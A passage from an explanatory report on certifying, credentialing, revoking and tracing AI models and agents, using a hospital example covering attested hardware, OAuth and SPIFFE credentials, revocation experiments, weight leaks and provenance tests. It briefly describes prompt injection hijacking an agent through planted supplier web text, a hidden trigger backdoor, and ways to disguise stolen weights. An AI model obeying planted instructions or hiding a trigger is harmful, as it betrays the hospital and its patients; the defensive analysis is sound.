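Cai and colleagues describe secure hardware as moving trust from the company running the model to the company that made the chip. This is probably better for most hospitals, since a chip maker gains little from misrating their patients. But the makers' record is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such security features made by Intel and AMD. Experts they interviewed said hardware companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

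Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each relying party can choose which report to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because breaking any one of the enclaves would expose the weights and test questions. Rival governments might not trust any available maker. Baker and colleagues describe taking apart a random sample of chips and comparing their circuits with the published design, which would be slow and expensive.

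The report proves that the certified weights produced a certain triage rating from certain notes, but even a flawless chip can't show that the rating is right. If the certifier's tests missed a hidden fault, the enclave will still run the faulty model. The company could also run the model several times on the same notes and send the hospital only the rating it prefers, with a genuine report attached. Grigor and colleagues' proofs don't prevent this selection either. The hospital could make it harder by having the enclave number its reports in sequence, so that any rating the company held back would leave a gap.

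## Credentials for AI agents and how they are withdrawn

A supplier that receives an order from a hospital's software cares more about whether the hospital will pay than about which model wrote the order. Increasingly, AI agents, meaning model instances with tools and a task, place such orders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next one.

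Suppose the hospital runs an agent that keeps its emergency department stocked by reading stock levels, ordering from outside suppliers and booking couriers. The agent's credential is what it presents to show that it may do these things. A complete credential would name the running instance, the person or firm it acts for, its permissions and the date the credential expires. An example is "Copy 7 of the purchasing agent may order medical supplies for the hospital, up to $10,000 in total, until 6 p.m. on Friday." An issuer can vouch for these details much more easily than for an error rate, because they don't depend on how well the model behaves.

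### From issue to expiry

Most systems use two credentials, one to identify the running process and one to record what somebody has authorised it to do.

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, covers the first. Otsuka and colleagues explain how SPIRE, the software that issues SPIFFE certificates, checks a program before issuing one. The hospital's administrators register the purchasing agent by listing facts about its process, such as the account it runs under, the hash of its packaged software and the cloud machine it runs on. When the agent starts and requests a certificate, SPIRE inspects the process and issues one only if these facts match, so another program on the same machine can't get the agent's certificate just by requesting it. The agent and the stock database then check each other's certificates, much as a browser checks a website's. The certificate is short-lived,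 and SPIRE replaces it automatically until the administrators remove the registration.

OAuth, which lets people give one program limited access to their account on another, covers permissions. The hospital's procurement manager logs in to an authorisation server and approves the task. The server gives the agent an access token, which lists the agent's permissions and the token's expiry date, and the agent attaches the token to each order. The supplier checks the token before accepting the order. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, recommends identifying the manager and the agent separately in the token. Many agents act under a person's own login, so the supplier can't tell from its records whether the manager or the agent placed an order.

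If the agent needs to exceed its limit at 2 a.m., the server can send a request to the manager's phone while the agent carries on with other work. This works for occasional requests, but South warns that people who receive thousands of them will approve them by reflex. A token may also expire before a long task is finished, and the agent then has to request a new one. If the manager has withdrawn permission by then, the server refuses to issue it. But a supplier that doesn't check with the server may keep accepting the old token until it expires.

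These tools are in real use. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block runs SPIFFE and OAuth together in production.

### Copies that share a credential

If the hospital runs two copies of the agent with the same token, the supplier can't tell them apart, so nobody can tell which copy sent a duplicate order. A copy that an intruder runs elsewhere with the same token looks identical too. Shared credentials are common. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities.

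The obvious remedy is to give each copy its own private key. The server ties each token to one key, and the copy signs every request with that key. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the key. The hospital can also withdraw one copy's credential and leave the others running. But an intruder who steals the key as well as the token can still impersonate that copy, and attackers have extracted keys even from secure chips.

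Short lifetimes limit how long an intruder can use a stolen key and token together, but agents act quickly. At one order a second, an intruder could place 600 orders before a ten-minute token expired. South therefore suggests limiting the number of uses. A token valid for 20 orders limits the damage to 20, however late the revocation arrives. A single server must keep the count, because an intruder could place 200 orders if ten suppliers each counted separately. Short lifetimes also offer little protection against an intruder who can start another copy of the agent on the hospital's machines, under the agent's account. That copy would match the registration, and SPIRE would issue it a genuine certificate.

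A third option is to look for simultaneous use. If each request carries a number one higher than the last, two copies sharing a credential will probably soon send the server the same number. Unlike the other two remedies, this can reveal a stolen key, but the server can't tell which copy is genuine and has to suspend both. A genuine agent that repeats a request after losing its connection could also trigger a false alarm. The method works only if the hospital's legitimate copies already have separate keys, because copies sharing a key would constantly trigger false alarms. Otsuka and colleagues list detecting replicated credentials as a research problem, so a hospital probably can't buy a dependable version yet.

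Giving each copy a separate key doesn't help when the owner benefits from having many copies. If a supplier rations a scarce drug to one box per customer, a hospital could run a hundred copies of its agent, each with its own genuine key. The supplier then needs credentials that name the hospital, so that it can count hospitals instead of agents.

A clinic that steals the agent's weights and software can run them and get a credential in its own name, but it can't order on the hospital's account without the hospital's keys.

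### When the model changes

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the agent's model on past orders. The OAuth token stays the same because it identifies the agent, not the weights. The SPIFFE certificate is affected only if the weights are in the software package whose hash SPIRE checks. In that case, SPIRE won't issue a certificate to the new version until an administrator registers its hash. But many agents call a model that another company hosts. If that company replaces the model, the hospital's package doesn't change, and both credentials stay valid.

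South describes adding the model's name, provider and version to the credential, so that a supplier could treat an unfamiliar model more cautiously. The supplier would usually have to trust the operator for these details. Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter proposal to put a hash of the weights in the agent's identity document. The hospital would then need a new identity for its agent after every update, however minor. For a hosted model, the hospital would have to rely on the host for the hash, preferably with a supporting attestation.

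As with the triage model, claims about the agent's behaviour need a new test after such a change, including any claim that it recognises fraudulent suppliers. A $10,000 limit still holds if the hospital's payment system enforces it. It would be sensible to put the two claims in separate certificates, so that an update doesn't void the certificate for the spending limit.

An agent can also go wrong while its model stays the same. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can take control of an agent mid-task by planting instructions in text it reads, such as a supplier's web page. The agent still holds its own keys and tokens, so every check on its credential passes. In that case, a spending limit outside the model protects the hospital better than any proof of the agent's identity.

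### Revoking an agent that has delegated its work

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. Suppose the purchasing agent divides its $10,000 among three sub-agents. The drug sub-agent may spend $6,000, the equipment sub-agent $3,000 and the courier sub-agent $1,000. Each permission should be narrower than the one it came from, so that no sub-agent can do more than the manager approved.

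The purchasing agent can narrow a permission in two ways. It can request a more restricted token for each sub-agent from the authorisation server, which is slower but lets the server track every token. Or it can use a token format, such as Macaroons or Biscuits, that lets any holder add restrictions and pass the token on without contacting the server. This suits groups of agents that change quickly, but the server may then lack a record of which tokens exist. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved.

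At noon the hospital discovers that its purchasing agent has been ordering from a fraudulent supplier. The hospital stops the agent's process and revokes the agent's token. The table lists what might still be running.

| Sub-agent | What remains after noon | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | An order in a wholesaler's queue, due for dispatch at 6 p.m. | The wholesaler checks the permission again just before dispatch |
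| Equipment | A token narrowed offline and valid until Friday | Every supplier that accepts the token learns of the revocation |
| Couriers | A pickup for the emergency department, and separate work for the hospital's laboratory | The courier firm cancels the first and keeps the second |

Revoking a token would no longer stop the drug order, because the wholesaler checked the token when it accepted the order. The laboratory authorised the courier sub-agent separately, so shutting down the sub-agent would also cancel legitimate deliveries of blood samples.

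*Delegation Rights* (2026), a legal proposal, argues that revocation should invalidate active credentials and stop pending automated actions. It also argues that users should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the underlying account. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol don't yet guarantee that pending actions will stop. Both treat cancellation as a request, which may arrive too late for the receiving system to carry out.

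Several existing tools help with parts of the problem. Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, an authorisation server can notify subscribed suppliers of a revocation, so they don't have to keep checking. Some companies store the real credentials in a vault and give each agent only a reference to them. They can then revoke access by cancelling the reference, and the agent has no reusable credential to leak. South also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from deleting its registration. If the hospital revokes the credentials but keeps the registration, the agent may later be able to get new ones.

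### Confirming that a revocation has taken effect

Two recent papers ask how the hospital could know that the revocation has worked.

Zhu and Wang (2026) propose two steps in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. First, a central ledger records that the purchasing agent's authority has ended, after which nobody can issue new credentials under it. Then each system that can turn a request into a real action, such as the wholesaler's dispatch software, installs a barrier against anything that relies on the old authority. The queued drug order fails at the barrier at 6 p.m., even though the wholesaler accepted it that morning. If the wholesaler dispatches another order at 12:03 and installs its barrier at 12:05, that order stands, but the wholesaler must provide a receipt for it.

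For shared agents, the system records each set of authorisations that would justify the work on its own. The courier sub-agent can keep delivering blood samples once the system has recorded that this work relies only on the laboratory's authority. If a delivery needed approval from both departments, losing either approval would stop it.

Messages between companies also need tracking, because a courier firm could truthfully report no outstanding work just before the wholesaler's booking arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore require every message sent to match one that another system has handled. The hospital then gets a verdict of finished, not finished or unknown. If a supplier doesn't reply, the verdict is unknown, however long the hospital waits.

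In the tests, a program had scheduled an action before the researchers intervened. The action went through in both runs where they only cancelled the task, and in the one run where they ended the authority in the ledger but installed no barrier. It failed in both runs with a barrier, and in two more where a program restarted or used out-of-date information. All 17 test cases gave the expected result, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified and rehashed. But everything ran locally, without any real suppliers, so the tests mainly show that the design works as intended. If a supplier won't install barriers or issue receipts, the hospital would get "unknown" every time.

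Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, study gateways, the servers that decide whether an agent may use a tool. Gateways often store permissions locally to save time, so a revocation has to reach each one. The paper divides this into six stages, numbered C0 to C5:

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the issuer's system queues a notice.
- C2: a receiving server acknowledges the notice.
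- C3: that server stores it.
- C4: every gateway starts refusing the agent.
- C5: no forbidden action takes effect during a set period.

The revocation counts as complete only if the issuer has recorded it and every gateway on an agreed list has passed C4 and C5. Reaching C3 isn't enough, because a receiving server may have stored the notice but failed to pass it on to the gateways, and the records up to C3 wouldn't show that failure.

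Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on 16 cloud machines. Eight were gateways, and two receiving servers were responsible for four gateways each. They sent a revocation through Keycloak, a widely used login system, and blocked one receiving server from contacting its gateways. Both servers acknowledged and stored the notice, but the agent's credential still worked for 112 of 225 test calls, and all 112 created a file or a database entry. The same happened in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. Once they removed the block, no calls got through.

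The researchers had assigned the 112 calls, just under half the total, to the blocked gateways, so the figure doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment shows only that a login system can report that a revocation succeeded while half the gateways still accept the agent. A smaller test with different policy software gave the same result.

They also tested a live agent running GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, on ten tasks involving files and databases. They revoked its authority after its first action. When the gateways received the notice, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the gateways didn't receive it, the agent made 344 further calls. The gateways allowed all of these calls, which changed files or databases 145 times. The agent completed its task in only 4 of the experiment's 60 runs, some of which had no revocation,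 so a more capable agent might do more damage in the same time.

Both methods need a complete list of the places where the agent could act. A supplier that a sub-agent found and never reported would be missing from the list. The hospital could avoid this by requiring the authorisation server to approve each new supplier, though that would lose some of the speed that makes sub-agents attractive.

### Orders placed after the authority ends

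Even if the hospital revokes every credential, it may still have to pay for what the agent orders afterwards. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. Actual authority is what the hospital has allowed. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the hospital, and that belief traces to something the hospital said or did. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that if an agent makes clear that it represents someone, either kind of authority binds that person and the outsider to the contract.

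Suppose the hospital told the wholesaler in January that its purchasing agent could place orders, and the wholesaler has filled them every week since. In June the hospital revokes the agent's authority but doesn't tell the wholesaler. A forgotten sub-agent then orders $4,000 of drugs. The hospital has given the wholesaler good reason to think the order is genuine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Drew v Nunn*, an 1879 English case in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority. The man was still liable to a trader who had dealt with the agent before and hadn't been told.

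Courts may not apply these rules directly to software, but they may well reach a similar result in another way. Blycha and colleagues also cite a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision against Air Canada, which had argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. An intruder's copy of the agent is a harder case because the hospital never presented the intruder as its representative. However, the hospital did lead the wholesaler to trust the credential the intruder is using.

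*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) says that the principal, here the hospital, is responsible for managing apparent authority, and that an outsider doesn't have to verify an agent's authority. This protects suppliers but gives them little reason to spend money on checking for revocations. The hospital could change this by contract. Blycha and colleagues suggest requiring each supplier to check the agent's authority, and agreeing that a revocation counts as notice from the moment it appears in a shared record. A supplier that ignored a failed check would then struggle to show that it had reasonably relied on the credential. Such a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and legislation would be needed to make the record count as notice to anyone else.

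Expiry has a legal advantage as well as a technical one. If a credential is marked as valid "until 6 p.m. on Friday", a supplier that can read it has had notice of the end date from the start and would find it hard to justify relying on it on Saturday.

### No common issuer

All of this assumes that the wholesaler has a reason to trust the hospital's credential. Browsers come with a list of trusted certification authorities, but no issuer is trusted by default for agents. SPIFFE works well within the hospital because the hospital controls the machines that SPIRE inspects. The wholesaler can't see those machines and has no particular reason to trust the hospital's inspection. Microsoft, Okta and others sell identity systems for agents, but South finds that these systems work together only to a limited extent.

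Reid and colleagues distinguish agents within one organisation, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. Existing credentials mostly serve the first group. In the second, a hospital and its regular suppliers, for example, could agree to accept credentials from one another's issuers. The gap in credentials is biggest for the third group, because an agent may deal with a company its owner has never heard of.

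Official standards work is at an early stage. Otsuka and colleagues report that in February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on agent identity that contains no implementation guidance. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a standards programme for agents the same month. A broader technical draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force still had "TODO Security" in place of its security section. MCP was revised in July 2026, but Blycha and colleagues, who cite that version, still find that current protocols can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent.

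Several proposals aim to fill the gap. In a federation, each organisation vouches for its own agents, and members recognise one another through a chain of signatures. Under Web Bot Auth, which the security company Cloudflare and others support, an agent signs each request to a website. The signature identifies the platform that runs the agent, not the customer it is working for. That may be enough for a website deciding whether to block a bot, but a wholesaler needs to know who will pay. In another approach, agents hold their own keys and identifiers without a central issuer, although Otsuka and colleagues point out that somebody still has to run the registries and revocation lists.

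Blycha and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposal, a registry, run or accredited by the state, that ties every agent to a person or company. Businesses would refuse any agent or copy that wasn't registered. A wholesaler could use the registry to look up who was responsible for an order and to learn of revocations. But this is their own design, and they list governance of the registry, a formal threat model and testing among their open questions. A single registry would also be an attractive target. If an intruder could create false entries, every business that relied on it would face the same problem browsers did after the DigiNotar breach.

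Critics of compulsory credentials worry about who would be left out. South expects strong identification to produce a two-tier web, in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Otsuka and colleagues argue that such rules favour organisations that can afford compliance staff rather than trustworthy ones. An honest agent run by a small charity might still fail the check. Otsuka and colleagues also expect employees with unregistered agents to move them to places where nobody keeps records, rather than stop using them.

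Credentials also make agents easier to track. If the hospital's agent used the same identifier with every supplier, anyone who combined the suppliers' records could work out a lot about its patients from the drugs it bought. Cryptographic methods can let an agent prove that it has permission without revealing its name. Otsuka and colleagues object that these methods hide the credential's contents but not when the agent used it or who checked it, much as online status checks for websites revealed to issuers which sites people were visiting. Investigators need to link an agent's actions, but privacy depends on keeping them separate, and Otsuka and colleagues know of no system that meets both needs.

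These objections are strongest against a rule that every agent must identify itself everywhere. They are weaker for a $4,000 drug order, because the wholesaler would also ask a human buyer for an account and an address. A reasonable start might be for existing business registers or banks to vouch for the hospital, and for the hospital to vouch for its agents. With several issuers, the failure of one wouldn't stop all trade. The wholesaler would have a named customer to bill, and an agent that was only checking the wholesaler's opening hours wouldn't need a credential.

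## Leaked weights and the search for unlicensed copies

A supplier can turn away an agent with a revoked credential, but someone who runs copied weights in private never has to show one. The developer then has to find the copy and get a person, a company or a court to act against it. Meta became the first large technology company to face this problem publicly when its LLaMA language models leaked in 2023.

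### The LLaMA leak

Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for the files, and Meta approved access case by case, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that applicants also had to accept a licence forbidding commercial use. About a week after the release, someone posted a link to the complete package on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

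The link was to a torrent, which lets everyone who has downloaded a file pass pieces of it on to others. Shutting down one computer doesn't stop this, because any other complete copy can supply the file. CyberScoop reported that several torrents of LLaMA were soon easy to find, and that somebody had asked Meta's researchers on their GitHub page to add a link to one.

Meta didn't deny the leak. It asked websites to remove the model under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners have infringing material taken down by notifying the site, without going to court. In one such request, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), Meta asked GitHub to take down llama-dl, a project for downloading the weights. The sender had reviewed a "representative number" of other users' copies of the project and alleged that most or all of the copies infringed too.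 GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the project's network, so it probably removed some that no one had checked.

Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that the affected user filed a counter-notice, arguing that the material didn't qualify for copyright. GitHub restored it, and Meta doesn't appear to have taken further legal action. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. A takedown notice can therefore quickly remove a file from a public site, but if the uploader objects, keeping it off for more than about two weeks may take a lawsuit.

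The takedowns probably made LLaMA harder to find on major sites, and the head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. But the takedowns had no effect on the torrents or on files that people had already downloaded. If the triage model leaked the same way, its developer could get it removed from the hubs, but this would not affect a clinic that already had the file.

### Later leaks and withdrawals

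In early 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan and beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was one of his company's older models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Because that customer had permission to use the model, checking customers' identities wouldn't have prevented the leak. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the leaked model was itself a derivative, which Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2.

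Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM 2 that April was more like a revocation than a leak. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft researchers published the model and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. The withdrawal was reported in the news, but it did not stop the copies from running.

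There seems to have been no confirmed public leak of a major developer's weights in 2025 or 2026. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes an error that exposed nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents, including drafts about an unreleased model, but it doesn't report any loss of weights. The lack of known leaks is only mildly reassuring, because a thief who wants to use a model has no reason to publish it. The public disputes of the past year have mostly been about openly published models whose licences limit what people may do with them.

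### What ending a licence does

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets Meta end the agreement if a user breaches its terms. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. Some clauses, such as those limiting Meta's liability, stay in force.

Suppose the triage model came with the same clause, the hospital broke one of the terms, and the developer ended the licence. The hospital would no longer have permission to run the model, and the developer could ask a court for damages or for an order to delete it. But ending the licence wouldn't change the weights, and the software that loads them doesn't check for a valid licence, so the model would keep rating patients until somebody at the hospital switched it off.

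A contract also generally binds only the people who agree to it. The developer can sue the hospital, but the certification body and the patients usually can't enforce the licence, because they aren't parties to it. The clinic with stolen weights never accepted the licence, so the developer has no agreement to end. The developer needs a right it can enforce without a contract, such as copyright.

Some licences end automatically. One from the National University of Singapore (NUS) terminates immediately if the user breaches a material term or sues the licensor. The licensor does not have to act, but a user could lose permission without realising it, and outsiders would find it even harder to tell who still had a licence.

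Terminating a licence is more complicated when the model has been fine-tuned. A Llama licence reproduced by CrowdStrike, a security company, says that, as between users and Meta, users own their modifications. A hospital that had trained an adapter could presumably keep it after termination, but the adapter would be useless without the base model. If the hospital had retrained all the weights, its changes would be mixed with the original weights in one file, and it would probably have to delete the whole file.

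Licence terms can also cover safety. The Llama 4 terms, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, require licensees to tell end users about known dangers of their AI systems. A hospital that knew its Llama-based model underestimated the seriousness of chest pain in women and told nobody could lose its licence. Such concealment would also be a sensible ground for revoking a safety certificate. However, the decision to revoke the licence is Meta's, and Meta may never hear of the problem.

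### Whether copyright protects weights

In its notice to GitHub, Meta assumed that it held copyright in LLaMA. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that the procedure covers only copyrighted material, and that facts, including data, generally don't qualify.

US copyright protects original expression by a human author. A training program computes the weights automatically and nobody chooses the individual numbers, so they look more like data or a machine part than a text. The main argument for protection is that developers choose the training data and design the training process, much as an editor chooses poems for an anthology. This argument seems weaker, because those choices are visible in the dataset and the code but hard to identify in the weights. But the llama-dl dispute apparently never reached a court, and courts in different countries may disagree.

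If copyright doesn't cover weights, the developer can still enforce its licence against people who accepted it. It might also bring a trade secret claim against whoever leaked the weights, but that claim would be weaker against later downloaders, because a file that anyone can download is hard to call secret.

### Which models count as descendants

A developer with a good legal claim still has to show that the suspect model was derived from its own, usually without a signed lineage record.

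People also disagree about which models count as related. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published a *Model Provenance Constitution* in 2026 to give them a common definition. A model descends from another if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- Its training began from the other model's trained weights.
- It learned from the other model through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs.
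- Somebody made it from the other model mechanically, for example by quantizing or merging.
- It is an exact copy.
- Any chain of these steps connects the two.

Cisco also lists eight kinds of resemblance that don't make two models related, including a shared architecture, tokenizer or training objective. Even Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are unrelated by this definition, because neither has weights derived from the other.

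In March 2026, outsiders suspected that Composer 2, a model from the programming-tool company Cursor, came from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to BestHub, an internal name for Composer 2 included "kimi-k2p5", and the two models had identical tokenizers. BestHub treats the tokenizers as confirmation, but neither clue is enough by Cisco's standard, because anyone can reuse a tokenizer or choose a name. Stronger evidence came from Cursor's co-founder, who acknowledged the open base model in a public reply.

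Cisco treats models as unrelated when the evidence is ambiguous, reasoning that a false accusation does immediate harm, while other reviews can catch a missed link. That is a good rule for licence disputes but a poor one for safety. If the certifier finds a dangerous fault in the triage model, wrongly clearing a related model could lead to a death, whereas wrongly suspecting an unrelated one only leads to an unnecessary retest.

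### Comparing weights

A developer that obtains the suspect file can compare its weights with the original's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models began training from independent random weights. Each layer of a network contains many units in an arbitrary order, and rearranging them along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. If two models began independently, unit 5 in one should have no more in common with unit 5 in the other than with unit 800. Fine-tuning normally keeps the original model's order, so units in the same position stay similar.

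The test measures how similar the two models are, then repeatedly shuffles one model's units and measures again. If k of T shuffled versions are at least as similar as the unshuffled one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1).

If none of 999 shuffled versions is as similar as the original, p is 1/1,000. Independent models would produce a result that extreme at most once in a thousand comparisons, whatever data they trained on. In the paper, the tests correctly identified every related pair among all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models. They still worked when one model had been extensively fine-tuned.

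A thief could defeat the simple version by reordering the stolen model's units, which takes almost no effort. The paper therefore includes another test that first matches units by how they respond to text. It reports that this test still works when someone has deliberately disguised the model or changed its architecture, and that it can identify which parts of a model came from another.

The test's results won't always agree with Cisco's definition. Cisco counts a distilled model as a descendant, but the test should find it independent if it started from its own random weights. The test might also link two training runs that Cisco calls unrelated, because runs with the same random seed can start from identical weights.

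A badly chosen comparison can also lead to a false accusation. Upstage, a South Korean developer, had said it trained its Solar Open 100B model from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that on 1 January 2026 another company's chief executive claimed Solar came from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. He cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals passing through a model.

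LayerNorm weights are often positive numbers of similar size, and any two lists of such numbers have a high cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two lists are. For example, (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But their correlation, which measures whether they rise and fall together, is −0.5.

The next day, Upstage showed its training logs and intermediate versions to about 70 people from industry and government, according to Digital Today. The accuser's own analysis, *solar vs glm*, concludes that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle the question. It found a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and a known derivative, and about 0.02 for an unrelated model. Upstage could answer the charge quickly because it had kept its records, but a smaller developer might not have kept them.

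### Comparing outputs

If a company runs the suspect model behind a service, the developer can see only its answers. Auditors can use answers to check whether a service runs a certified model, but a derivative's answers will differ from its parent's, so the developer has to look for similarities between them.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same prompts to different models and counts how often two of them produce the same next token. It then tests whether a suspect model agrees with its possible parent significantly more often than with unrelated models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the links it reported between models were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. Since fine-tuning is the most common way to make a derivative, the 80% to 90% figure is also a rough estimate of how often the resemblance survives fine-tuning.

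Tests with more prompts found more of the real links but also more false ones. Suppose the suspect agrees with a candidate parent on 38% of prompts and with an unrelated model on 36%. With 3,000 prompts, the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 30,000, it is about 5, so the test would report a link. But even a real gap may have an innocent cause, such as similar training data.

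The triage model would be harder to recognise this way because it gives only five possible ratings. Any competent model will rate a cardiac arrest as most urgent, so agreement on clear cases is weak evidence of copying. The developer would do better to use unusual cases that its own model gets wrong, since an unrelated model is less likely to make the same mistakes.

### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also put a watermark in the model before releasing it. Mensch said Mistral's leaked model was watermarked. If every customer's copy has a different watermark, the developer can trace a leaked copy to the customer who originally received it.

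The developer could mark the model by training it to answer ten meaningless questions with secret four-digit numbers. A model that guessed four-digit numbers at random would get at least three right about once in 8 billion attempts. The developer can therefore check a remote service with ten questions, and fine-tuning would have to erase at least eight of the answers to hide the mark. The triage model would need more questions because it has only five possible ratings. An unrelated model that chose ratings at random would match 14 secret ratings about once in 6 billion attempts.

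A fingerprint doesn't help with a model that leaked without one. Producing its secret questions in court may reveal them, and other thieves can then train the answers away. A thief can also add a fingerprint and claim to be the original developer, so the real developer should deposit a dated hash of its questions with someone independent. A secret answer works like the three-word trigger that Qi and colleagues hid in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the certifier of a medical model would want to know that the fingerprint can't affect the model's ratings of real patients.

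### Searching two million models

A search for unlicensed copies involves far more comparisons than these experiments did. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) counted 1.4 million models on Hugging Face. Of the links they charted between models, 50% were fine-tuning, 33% adapters, 10% quantization and 4% merging. An adapter file doesn't contain the parent's weights, so comparing the two models' files directly wouldn't reveal the parent.

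Suppose a site hosts 2,000,000 models, of which 5,000 are derivatives of the triage developer's model. A test detects 95% of derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated models. It flags 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750 derivatives and 0.001 × 1,995,000 = 1,995 unrelated models, so about 70% of its flags are correct. If the developer sent a takedown notice for every flag, nearly 2,000 notices would go to developers of unrelated models, and the 250 derivatives that the test missed would stay on the site.

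The share of correct flags depends heavily on how rare derivatives are. If half the models in a benchmark are derivatives, a test that finds 90% of them, and whose flags are right 95% of the time, wrongly flags about 4.7% of unrelated models. The table shows what would happen if the developer used that test on the whole site, or used the original test only on models with the right architecture.

| Search | Derivatives flagged | Unrelated models flagged | Flags that are right |
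|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000,000 models, 0.1% false alarms | 4,750 | 1,995 | 70% |
| 200,000 models with the same architecture, 0.1% false alarms | 4,750 | 195 | 96% |
| All 2,000,000 models, 4.7% false alarms | 4,500 | About 95,000 | Under 5% |

Cisco's free comparison tool checks the architecture first, which takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The second row holds only if every derivative kept the original architecture, so a builder could avoid detection by changing it, and the search would miss many distilled models.

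People would still need to review the flags. At an hour each, the 6,745 flags in the first row would take one reviewer more than three years. A second test with the same error rates would cut the false alarms from 1,995 to about two, but only if the two tests' errors were unrelated. Two output tests might both wrongly flag a model that was trained on similar data but isn't descended from the original, so it would be better to follow an output test with a comparison of weights.

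### Where enforcement can act

Enforcement is easiest at hosting sites, because they hold the files and can remove them without a court order. Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a free software project for removing models' refusal training. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, Heretic removed its Llama derivatives from all the repositories it controlled. It could not remove copies that other people had already downloaded.

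Companies that sell access to a model have to advertise, so they're easy to find. Willison (2026) reports that the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires model-hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement before using it commercially. Seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, so Moonshot could see on a public page which companies to ask about an agreement. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, Meta's Muse Spark Open has a similar $20 million threshold. Cloud companies that only rent out machines are less able to help find unlicensed copies, because they may not know which models their customers run, and secure enclaves are designed to hide this from them.

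Commercial users have customers and reputations to protect. Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with over $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. BestHub puts Cursor's revenue at about $167 million a month and says Composer 2 didn't display the name prominently. Cursor's co-founder replied after a Moonshot employee publicly demanded compliance and payment. Whether Cursor had broken the licence would also depend on any separate agreement covering its use of the model.

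Searches will mostly miss copies on private machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that people can run open weights on their own hardware, where the developer has little insight into what they do. The clinic may be easier to catch than a hobbyist, because it has staff who might report it and records that a health regulator could inspect. Someone who runs the triage model on a laptop at home and tells nobody can probably keep using it indefinitely.

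## Models and chips that need a licence to run

Revoking a certificate or cancelling a licence doesn't stop the weights from running, so several proposals would put a check inside the model or the chip. When permission ran out, the system would stop or become useless, even if nobody else knew about it.

### What OML asks of a locked model

In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) propose that such a model should be open-access, monetizable and loyal, which gives the paper its name. Open access means that a hospital, for example, can download the model and run it on its own machines, so patients' notes stay in the building. The weights stay hidden, much as a compiled program hides its source code. Monetizable means that the owner can charge for each use, and loyal means that the model gives no useful answer until the owner has approved that use. In a talk also titled *OML*, Cheng (2025)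 says the idea began in 2024 as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency.

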